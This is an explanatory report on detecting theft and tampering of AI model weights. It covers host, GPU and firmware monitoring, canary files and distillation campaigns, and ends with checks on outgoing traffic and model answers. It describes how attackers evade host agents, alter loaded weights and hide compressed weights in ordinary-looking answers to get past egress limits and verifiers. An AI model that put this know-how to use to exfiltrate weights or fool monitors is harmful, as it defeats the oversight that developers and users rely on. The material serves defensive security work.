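Since the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, a company needs to notice when an intruder gets near them. The usual tools come from office networks. A small monitoring program on each machine, called an agent, reports which programs start and which files they open. Other sensors record network traffic, and a central system searches all the records. These tools also run on AI servers but work less well there because much of the normal activity resembles an attack.

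Large file transfers are a weaker sign of theft in AI systems than in an office, where an account that copies 400 GB overnight looks suspicious. A company that starts 50 inference servers a day for the 397 GB Qwen model moves about 20 TB of weights in normal operation, so a thief's copy would add only 2% to that day's traffic.

New code is just as common. Researchers write programs in notebooks, run them a minute later, and install packages and models from public hubs. A rule that flags every program nobody has run before would raise alerts all day. Anomaly detection also needs a history to compare with, but a container may run for twenty minutes and then disappear along with its local records. It helps to build the history around something that lasts, such as a job's service account or the image it starts from, and to send records off the machine as soon as they are created.

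GPUs leave few records. Standard monitoring measures how busy a GPU is, how much memory it uses and how hot it gets, so illicit cryptocurrency mining can look like training. Security Arsenal, a security company, writes that most endpoint and network tools cannot monitor operations in GPU memory and detect only their effects, such as driver errors. Attackers can sometimes switch off even the basic measurements. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in the NVIDIA program that publishes them. Anyone who could reach the program over the network could crash it without logging in, and hundreds of GPU servers were exposed. A company should therefore treat a GPU monitor that stops reporting as a possible sign of an attack, although ordinary restarts also interrupt reporting.

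Security teams describe attacks on AI systems with a shared catalogue called MITRE ATLAS. It extends ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks, and both group techniques by the attacker's goal. ATLAS separates copying a model through its inference interface from stealing the files by ordinary hacking. A team can mark which techniques its records would reveal. However, ATLAS doesn't supply working detection rules, and a mark shows only that a rule exists, not that it works.

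### Loading data and models

Outside files enter an AI system when a job loads a dataset or a model. The useful records are each file's source and hash, the account that requested it, and everything the loading program did while reading it. A scanner can also read the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and flag any that would run system commands.

Data-processing workers are programs that turn raw files into training examples. They rarely need a shell, the program that executes typed commands, but an attacker who has hidden code in a dataset usually wants one. One of the better detection rules therefore raises an alarm whenever a data-processing worker starts a shell or a download tool.

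Legitimate code also starts shells and other programs. A worker may call a video converter through a shell, and PyTorch may run a C compiler the first time a job needs a new piece of GPU code. The company can list the programs that each image is expected to start. It can also wait for a second sign before raising an alarm, such as the new shell reading cloud credentials or contacting an address that this type of job has never used. If workers started 1,000 harmless shells a day and 1% of them happened to show the second sign, the combined rule would raise ten false alarms instead of 1,000. It would still catch most intruders, though a step later, because they need credentials or an outside connection to get any further.

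A detection rule that works well on production servers can be useless in a research cluster. For example, some models on public hubs come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs only if the user sets an option that allows it. Setting that option is a good reason for an alarm on a production server, where every model has been through review, but people in a research cluster set it every day. Companies therefore get much better results from detection if they keep research and production on separate machines, with separate accounts and rules.

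### Hosts, containers and the cluster

An agent on the host records processes, logins, file access and network connections. The cluster keeps its own log. In Kubernetes, nearly every administrative action goes through one central interface, which can record who asked for what. Some useful rules for an inference cluster raise an alarm when:

- someone opens a command line inside a running inference pod;
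- a new pod asks for access to the host's own disk or to all its devices;
- a service account reads passwords or keys that belong to another team's jobs;
- a program uses a GPU that the scheduler hasn't assigned to any job.

Engineers who are fixing a broken service cause many of the false alarms, because they open command lines in pods and start containers with extra permissions. Storage drivers and monitoring agents also cause them, because they need deep access to the host. The company can reduce false alarms by requiring engineers to open a repair ticket before they connect, so that the rule flags only sessions that don't match an open ticket.

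A stolen login key is harder to spot, because the login itself is valid. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes a breach at Brev, an NVIDIA service that gives developers access to rented GPUs. The keys that may have been exposed open customers' virtual machines. An investigation found unauthorised activity that spanned 16 days, but no evidence that anyone had misused the keys. Customers have the best chance of catching a stolen key in use if they keep a record of where each key normally connects from. Keys that expire after a few hours would help more, since most would stop working before anyone looked at the alarm.

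A deeper weakness of host agents is that they depend on the system they are watching. An intruder who controls the operating system's kernel can hide processes from the agent or feed it false records. *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026) says, "You cannot trust a host to report its own compromise." Its example is io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program queue many file and network operations without making a separate system call for each. Many agents work by watching system calls, so they miss the queued operations. A program still has to make a system call to set up the queue, and a rule can flag that call, so the post slightly overstates the problem when it describes malware that uses io_uring as entirely outside the system-call layer. However, fast storage software also uses io_uring, so on AI servers the rule would need a list of exceptions.

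### Registries, weight storage and canaries

Cloud storage can record every read of a weights file, along with the account, the network address and the number of bytes. Amazon and Google leave these records off by default for ordinary storage buckets, so a company that has never turned them on can't find out afterwards who read its model.

A rule for first-time readers works like this:

1. The company lists every account that has read the weights bucket in the past 90 days.
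2. When an account that isn't on the list reads a weights file, the rule raises an alarm.
3. An analyst checks whether the account belongs to a new deployment or a new member of staff.
4. If it does, the account joins the list.

Loading software usually fetches a large file in pieces. If each piece is 64 MB, one download of the Qwen model produces about 6,200 log entries, so the rule has to group the entries by account and file before it raises an alarm. The remaining false alarms come from new services, backup jobs and researchers who change teams. If 30 accounts a month gain a legitimate reason to read the weights, the rule produces about one false alarm a day, which an analyst can easily check.

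This check misses a thief who has stolen the account of a regular reader. The company can catch some of these thefts with rules based on how the account is supposed to be used. If an account belongs to the inference servers, any read from outside their network breaks the rules at any hour, even if the account has read the file before. Each time a server starts, it should make one request to the key service to unwrap the data key, so a request with no matching server start deserves attention. Servers that crash and restart repeatedly will cause some false alarms.

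Registries also record who uploads a model version and who marks it as approved. A rule can flag a version that didn't come from the company's build system, or an approved label that someone has moved to a different file. These rules mainly catch tampering, but urgent repairs and rollbacks to an older version also trigger them.

Decoys avoid most of the need to define normal behaviour. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*, a post that appears to date from mid-2024, describes a decoy model that raises an alarm when someone opens it. It makes use of the danger in pickle files:

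1. A security engineer registers a unique internet hostname with Thinkst, a company that runs a service for decoys.
2. A script adds a short piece of code to a pickle model file. When a program loads the file, the code looks up that hostname, and the model otherwise works as before.
3. The engineer gives the file a tempting name and puts it in a private storage bucket that staff have no reason to search.
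4. If an intruder copies the file and loads it, the lookup reaches Thinkst, which alerts the company.

Because each hostname is unique, the alert also shows which bucket the file came from. It can arrive from the thief's own computer, long after the thief has left the company's network. But a careful thief can avoid triggering the alert by inspecting the file first or loading it on a machine with no internet connection. Since NVIDIA's post, PyTorch has changed its standard loader to refuse arbitrary code by default, so a thief using a current version would probably get an error instead of setting off the alarm. NVIDIA prefers the safetensors format, which can't carry such code. A decoy in that format can still work if the company uses its storage log to trigger an alarm whenever the file is read. That alarm comes earlier, but backup software and indexing jobs can set it off unless the company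 excludes them.

Some detection tools are now made specifically for AI systems, which was not the case when the post was written. It said that companies watched AI models with the same tools as any other sensitive data, and that "no detection capability focuses on the unique nature of AI/ML". Since then, Splunk, which makes software for searching security records, has written detection rules for a model server, and the security company Elastic has its own rules. NVIDIA sells a detection system that runs on network cards in AI data centres, and model providers have built classifiers to recognise attempts to copy a model through its answers. These tools vary greatly in quality.

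### Firmware and network cards

A server contains several small computers that run beneath its operating system. The most powerful is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators install firmware and change settings remotely, even when the server is switched off. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's attack researchers, reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and nine working exploits. An intruder in the BMC can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system, and monitoring software on the host may never detect the intrusion.

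Intrusion detection at the hardware and firmware level can use firmware versions and hashes, measurements taken while the machine starts, logins to the baseboard management controller (BMC), and counts of memory errors. A rule can flag firmware whose hash the manufacturer hasn't published, or a BMC login from outside the management network. Routine updates and replacement parts cause most of the false alarms. Manufacturers sometimes ship firmware revisions before publishing the hashes, and these revisions look the same as tampering until someone asks the manufacturer.

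Memory errors matter because a very small change can ruin a model. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. In the common 16-bit format for storing fractions, some bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by 2¹⁶ to give 32,768, which swamps the other values in the calculation. Attackers flip a bit by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells until the electrical disturbance changes it. GPUs with error correction repair most single flips and count them, so a sudden rise in corrected errors may be a sign of an attack, though more often it means the memory is wearing out.

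An attack that cuts a model's accuracy to 0.1% is easy to notice. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a firmware and hardware security company, demonstrated a subtler attack with NVIDIA's help, which changes the weights after the server has loaded and verified them. In a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium calls the result an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the checks and the state that produces the answers.

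According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, researchers remotely altered model weights in two demonstrations. In one, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the compromise as invisible to traditional security controls. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, explains that the easiest way in is through the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. Geller also quotes the report's warning that an attacker could bias models that write software towards a particular insecure pattern.

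NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. Both companies have a commercial interest, but their statements are compatible, because the attacker needs privileged access to the server and confidential computing exists largely to keep a privileged host out of the model's memory. On the many servers that don't use it, the demonstration shows a real blind spot. Two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed the findings. The blind spot also matters for theft, because an intruder who can change weights in memory can usually read them.

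To detect a change to weights already loaded into GPU memory, the operator could hash them there at intervals and compare the result with the value from loading time. Checking the file again would not reveal the change, since the file is still correct. The GPU can read its own memory quickly, so hashing need not slow the service much. However, an intruder who controls the driver could supply the expected hash. The operator could also ask the model a fixed set of test questions, but a narrow change might not affect any of the answers.

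If the detector runs off the host, an intruder who takes over the host's kernel doesn't automatically control the detector too. The detector can run on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. NVIDIA sells a DPU called BlueField, and its DOCA Argus software uses the card to inspect the host's memory for signs of an attack. The card can also prove its identity and firmware version by attestation, which gives the company using it some assurance about the detector itself.

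NVIDIA's announcement, in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Bringing Cybersecurity Platform to Every AI Factory*, promises that Argus eliminates false positives by concentrating on well-known attackers. No detector achieves this on varied traffic, and if Argus reports only what matches a known attacker, it will tend to miss new ones. Argus also has to interpret raw memory whose layout changes with each kernel version, so the operator has to keep the card's software compatible with the host's. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advises companies to check whether their existing monitoring covers network cards and storage, and to arrange substitutes rather than wait for a planned combination of NVIDIA's hardware with CrowdStrike's detection software.

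### Requests to the model

The inference interface is where users send requests. Its log can record the account, the network address, the time, the model, the length of the request and answer, and often the text. The simplest such log covers a single model server.

Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own computers. Splunk's *Ollama Possible Model Exfiltration Data Leakage* is an experimental rule for its log. According to Splunk's description, the rule detects someone who repeatedly queries the addresses where Ollama lists its models and their settings. This could expose a model's architecture or its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives it. It would not expose the weights. The search itself does something different:

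1. It extracts the response time, the sender's address and the requested path from each log line.
2. It keeps only requests that took more than 55 seconds.
3. It groups these by sender and path in 15-minute windows and averages their response times.
4. It labels a group "high" severity if the average is above 50 seconds.

The search doesn't check whether a request went to one of the listing addresses, or whether the sender made more than one request. Listing a model's settings normally takes a fraction of a second, so the rule would miss the behaviour in its description and flag a user who asked for a long answer. The rule labels every result "high" because the second step has discarded anything that took 55 seconds or less. It probably also misses most slow requests. Ollama normally logs 65 seconds as "1m5s", but the rule's pattern matches a plain number of seconds, so it would catch only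 requests that took between 55 and 60 seconds.

Splunk ships the rule switched off, states that its researchers have not fully tested it, and lists two of its automatic tests as failing. A customer who turned it on would get results once an hour from records that are 10 to 70 minutes old. A working version could count requests to the listing addresses and flag any sender with more than 20 in 15 minutes. Splunk lists dashboards, health checks and deployment software, which all use these addresses, as likely false positives. A dashboard that polls every 30 seconds makes 30 requests in 15 minutes, so the customer would have to exclude its monitoring machines.

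An outsider can also do worse to an Ollama server than read its settings. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes how researchers reached Ollama through a flaw in another NVIDIA product and made lasting changes to a model's behaviour. They used DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website tricks the visitor's browser into sending requests to a service on a private network. A rule on requests that create or replace a model would be more useful against this kind of attack and cause fewer false alarms, because people change models much less often than they list them.

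A provider that sells access to a model has many more accounts to watch, and thieves will gain access to some of them. A stolen API key, the secret that identifies a customer's program, lets a thief use the model at the customer's expense. As with a stolen bank card, the signs include requests from a new country or hosting company, a jump in daily use to many times its usual level, and requests from two distant places at once. Honest customers can produce the same signs when they launch a product, change cloud provider or use a private network service. A provider can therefore begin with a mild response, such as a spending limit and a message to the customer, and block the key only if the customer doesn't recognise the activity.

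Stolen accounts also help with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but competitors also use distillation to copy a rival's model, and encrypting the weights can't stop them. Providers have published figures for 2026 that show the scale of this copying.

| Disclosed | Provider | Alleged copier | Accounts | Exchanges |
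|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Not named | Not stated | Over 100,000 prompts |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba's Qwen lab | 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Not stated | 151 million |

Google described prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. Anthropic's February figures come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. The June figures come from Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation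 Attacks* (2026) gives the September figure and adds that the campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. The rise from 29 to 151 million may partly reflect better detection, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted over the nine months from December 2025 to August 2026.

A limit on each account would not have caught the June campaign, which spread nearly 29 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts, or about 1,160 each. If the campaign lasted two months, the average account made about 19 exchanges a day, and a programmer could easily make more than that in a morning. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to find out which accounts belong together.

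To detect coordinated attempts to copy its models, Anthropic compares payment methods, network addresses, timing and prompts across accounts. Its example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look like the production of training data. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of several types. Resellers make detection even harder by mixing a copier's requests with those of unrelated customers, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

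Some honest customers also look like a network. A university may have thousands of accounts that share an address and a payment method, and a class may send nearly the same prompt on the same afternoon. Researchers who test models send long series of similar questions. Anthropic has to distinguish these customers from copiers without being able to see how the answers are used.

Late detection is less disastrous with distillation than with stolen weights. A thief can copy a weights file in minutes, but distillation takes weeks, and closing the accounts halfway through denies the copier the remaining answers. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic also watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. By then, MiniMax already had millions of answers that nobody could take back.

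In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes this as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which record the model's working and are especially valuable for training. Distillers can still collect ordinary answers. The figure can include only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so the measured amount would also fall if some distillers had learned to hide better. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports that Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, though Anthropic acknowledged in a February post that a new account replaces each one it bans.

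The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At that rate, every 100 million legitimate requests could produce up to 100,000 wrong blocks. No team could investigate that many alarms by hand, but the system simply refuses the request, so a mistake has almost no effect on the provider. It can cost the customer money, because Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even though the model gave no answer.

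Smaller providers can use the same signals. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google's threat researchers advise any company that sells access to a model to watch for patterns that resemble copying. But a provider with a few hundred customers has less traffic to compare and can't see whether the same network is also querying its competitors. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers partly for this reason.

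### Monitoring a sealed machine

Confidential computing removes many of the records described above. When a developer's model runs in a confidential virtual machine on a bank's server, the barrier that keeps the bank's administrators away from the weights also keeps out the bank's monitoring agent. A network card that inspects the host's memory can't read the protected part either, because the CPU blocks access by ordinary devices. If an intruder gets in through a bug in the inference server, the host's tools can't monitor what happens next.

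The most thorough option is to install an agent inside the protected machine, where it can record processes and file access as usual. But the agent then runs beside the readable weights, often with the highest privileges, so the developer has to trust the company that makes it. Many agents also let a security analyst open a command line remotely, which a sealed machine is supposed to prevent. The developer and the bank may also disagree about who should receive the records, since these could expose the developer's model to the bank or the bank's data to the developer.

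An agent inside also changes the machine's measurements, so each new version needs approval before the key broker will accept it. For the developer with 20 customers and 40 changes a month, updating each customer's agent monthly would raise the total to 60. The agent's maker can avoid some of these approvals by sending new detection rules as data, which the startup measurement doesn't cover, but then a privileged program runs on rules that nobody has approved. Such updates can also do damage by accident, as in July 2024, when a faulty one from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

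Measured logging is a more modest approach, in which the developer builds a small logging program into the approved image so that attestation covers it. The program records a fixed set of events, such as program starts, failed requests and new connections, and sends each one out immediately. It can also chain the entries together with hashes, as the hardware does when it measures software at startup. If the machine signs each link and the host deletes an entry on its way out, the next link won't match the entries received. An intruder who takes over the machine can stop the log or invent later entries, but can't change those already sent. The main drawback is that the program records only the types of event its designers anticipated, and adding a new type requires building and approving a new image.

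An attacker could also use the log to smuggle data out of the machine. At 10 KB a second, the 397 GB Qwen model would take well over a year to extract, but the 32-byte data key would fit in a single line. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting log entries to fixed event codes and numbers, and by erasing the key once the weights are loaded. Fixed codes also keep users' prompts out of the log, though they leave an investigator with much less information.

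The simplest option is to watch the machine only from outside, which requires no new software in the image. The host can still monitor when the machine connects, to which address and how much data it sends, and the key broker can still monitor requests for the key. NVIDIA's design for customers' clusters permits so few connections that any attempt to make another is a clear warning sign. Monitoring from outside is still very limited. An intruder who read the weights and hid them in ordinary answers would use only the permitted connection to the gateway. Because that traffic is encrypted, the host could detect the theft only from the unusual amount of data the machine was sending.

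## Detecting weights as they leave over the network

A company can measure how much data leaves a machine even when it can't read the data, and the volume can reveal a theft because model weights are large. Copying the 397 GB Qwen model takes about 53 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, 3.7 days at 10 Mbit/s and 37 days at 1 Mbit/s. A cap on egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or data centre, can therefore slow a theft enough for someone to notice it.

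Text uses very little network capacity. A token takes up about four bytes, so a server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends about 0.3 Mbit/s, and at that rate the Qwen file would take 115 days to send. But a cap on outgoing traffic has to allow for busy periods, and a thief can use the spare capacity the rest of the time. If a service sends 10 Mbit/s on average and 30 at its peak, a cap of 30 leaves an average of 20 Mbit/s spare, which is enough to send the file in under two days without slowing down any customer. The company can catch this by comparing the number of bytes sent with the length of the model's answers. To pass that check, a thief has to hide the weights inside the answers.

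### The case for a cap on total output

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposed a stricter limit. If a data centre never sends out as much data as the weights contain, an attacker can't steal the whole model over the network, even with full control of every inference server.

This works only if customers need less data than that. Greenblatt argued that they might, at least for a developer's best model. A developer that expected to generate far more text than it trained on would usually do better to spend more on training. By a common rule of thumb, training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so the model's lifetime output should be within a few orders of magnitude of its size. Prompts don't count towards the data limit because they are incoming traffic.

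Greenblatt's example is a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. As plain text, the books would take up about 3,200 TB, or 32 times the size of the weights. To shrink them, the company could place a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts what the strong one will write, so the inner copy has to send only the information needed to correct its predictions. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, the same as the weights, and at 0.1 bits they would take up 10 TB. In a small experiment, this method needed less than 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

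*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) extends the idea. The most capable model would answer only short questions from a weaker gateway model, within a strict limit on bits, and the gateway would write the full text for the user.

Greenblatt, who disclaims expertise in security, gave the proposal a 25% chance of forcing thieves to break in physically, at low cost to the defender, and a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without that guarantee. It works less well for cheap, popular models, because they generate far more text relative to their size. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of a 1 TB model whose service sends about 1,000 GB a day. A cap on outgoing data at that level would delay a thief by only a day.

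Anthropic has used egress caps since at least May 2025, when its *Activating ASL3 protections* called them "preliminary". They limit traffic out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. The announcement gave no figure for the cap. Anthropic expected to lower it over time, until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very hard to steal the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection more generally.

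The caps were still in place in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report. Anthropic's report lists ten controls on the weights, including egress limits, but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell how complete the egress limits are. Anthropic does not expect these protections to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown flaws, and it believes no frontier developer can stop them. It also expects more attempts at theft, partly because its measures against distillation make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

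### How long a hidden theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, offer a simple model of a theft through the answers. The attacker controls an inference server and can read the weights, but has no physical access to the building. Because the company inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts under the attacker's control. The theft takes

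*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

days, where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction of that size left after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts and *s* the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues call *c* the compression ratio but set it to 1/32, so a smaller *c* means a smaller file. If the company has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability

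(1 − *p*)ᵀ.

Take the two-byte version of the Qwen model, which has about 6.35 trillion bits, and the values that Brown and colleagues chose for a very large service. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the output. Without compression, the theft takes

6.35 × 10¹² / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) ≈ 1,323 days.

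With a 0.1% chance of detection per day, the attacker has a 27% chance of finishing the transfer. Compressing the weights 16-fold cuts the time to 83 days and raises the chance of finishing to 92%.

The type of output matters even more than compression. For the same model and accounts, the table uses Brown and colleagues' estimates of how much data each type of use involves.

| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 16-fold compression |
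|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 1,323 days | 83 days |
| Text and one image | 26 days | 39 hours |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 31 hours | 2 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 50 minutes | 3 minutes |

A company that offers voice or video can avoid most of this risk by generating them on separate machines, as Brown and colleagues suggest. The server with the language model's weights then sends only text, under its own tight limit on outgoing data, even if the service as a whole sends a lot.

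The success rates depend heavily on *p*, which is an assumption. If the company had a 5% chance of detecting the theft each day, the attacker's chance of finishing in 83 days would fall from 92% to 1.4%. The formula also keeps the chance of detection the same however many accounts the attacker uses, although more accounts would give the company more to notice. The assumed 200,000 accounts are eight times the number Anthropic reported for the distillation campaign it disclosed in June. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed theft would take almost 23 years.

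### How small a stolen model can be

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work immediately and run fast. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief could therefore compress a model. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest entries from a shared list, stored corrections for part of the error, rebuilt the model and trained it again. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

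| Model | Repair training | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 50 million tokens | 1.52 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per weight, a size at which a standard compression method scored no better than guessing. The repair training used about 0.01% as much data as the original training. Applying the same repair training to random weights also did no better than guessing, so a thief does need the compressed weights.

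This compression is about 14-fold (16 divided by 1.15), not 16-fold as Brown and colleagues say. It is only sevenfold for the many companies that already serve their models at one byte per weight. The MMLU score also understates the damage. The model's average error in predicting ordinary text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B lost 22 points at 1.52 bits, almost half its margin over guessing, though it had only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model. Brown and colleagues still suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. They did not rebuild the compressed 70-billion-parameter model and test its answers, so it is not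 known whether it would work.

If the 1.15-bit result held for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, the stolen file would be 57 GB. Under the limit of 400 KB an hour that RAND suggested for researchers' access, sending it out would take about 16 years, compared with more than 50 for a four-bit copy. Compression is a much bigger problem under a looser limit, where it can shorten a theft from weeks to days.

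A developer can try to make its weights harder to compress, but this has had little effect so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to have less regular weights, which made them only 3–10% harder to compress. They also examined a 2023 proposal by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to rearrange the weights periodically, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but recovering a whole model this way was much harder, so rearranging may still slow a thief down.

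### Checking answers against the model

The other way to slow a theft is to reduce *s*, the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes a simple filter that flags text to which a second language model assigns low probability. This would catch long strings of random characters, but an attacker can encode data in the choice between ordinary words, since a sentence often has several plausible continuations.

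Inference verification can detect many of those choices. The server uses random numbers to choose among the model's possible next tokens. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out almost exactly what an honest server would have written. The system in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* works like this:

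1. A separate server logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server selects some of the answers at random, so that the inference server can't predict which ones.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each selected prompt and answer, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It scores each token the inference server returned, and security staff investigate large discrepancies.

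An exact comparison would cause too many false alarms. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding and occasionally the chosen token. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were close enough to a tie for this to happen.

The score separates these near-ties from more suspicious differences. In the widely used vLLM software, the server gives each candidate token *i* the total

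log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is its probability and *g*ᵢ a random number derived from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose three candidates have totals of 2.31, 2.29 and 0.40. An honest server should return the first. Rounding might explain the second, but it could hardly explain the third. The score estimates how likely it is that rounding errors would have put the returned token on top.

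Because the estimate is imperfect, about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore also checked how highly the model ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. A token with a bad score is "suspicious" if it was among roughly the model's top eight choices and "dangerous" if it was not.

The same scores limit how much data an attacker can hide. If the verifier would accept any of *k* tokens at a position, the attacker's choice among them carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and nothing for a single token. Adding up these limits gives the most that any hiding method could leak without failing the check. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total was less than 0.5% of what the attacker could send without verification, so the 1 TB model that would leave in a day under a cap alone would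 take more than 200 days.

That figure comes from 500 ordinary prompts with answers of up to 500 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could look for prompts and settings that produce more near-ties, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result: below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, then at 1% a 500-token answer would contain about five false flags, while at 0.01% only about one answer in twenty would contain any. Even at the lower rate, there would be far too many flags for staff to investigate them all, which is the base-rate problem again. The researchers leave the company to decide how to combine flags by customer, request or machine.

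Checking an answer takes much less computing than writing it. A model has to write one token at a time, but it can check every position of a finished answer in a single pass, which typically processes tokens three to ten times as fast. If checking an answer takes a third as much computing as writing it, checking 1% of all answers adds about 0.3% to the total computing.

A very large service can check much less than that. Suppose it sends 1 TB of text a day in answers of 2 KB each, and an attacker has altered 1% of them. Checking one answer in 5,000 would still find about a thousand altered answers a day. The checks also help find ordinary faults, because a misconfigured server produces the same kind of discrepancy as a compromised one.

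### Combining weak evidence over time

A patient attacker can keep every answer within normal variation, so the company has to combine evidence from many answers. But if it simply repeats a test with a 1% false-alarm rate after every answer for a year, the test will almost certainly raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper on verification.

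The company first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch that is too large to be an obvious near-tie. The monitor then starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each new answer, multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets λ, which controls how strongly it reacts, before it reads the answer.

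Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 4. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 4.6, and one without multiplies it by 0.6. If the server is honest, the average factor is

0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1,

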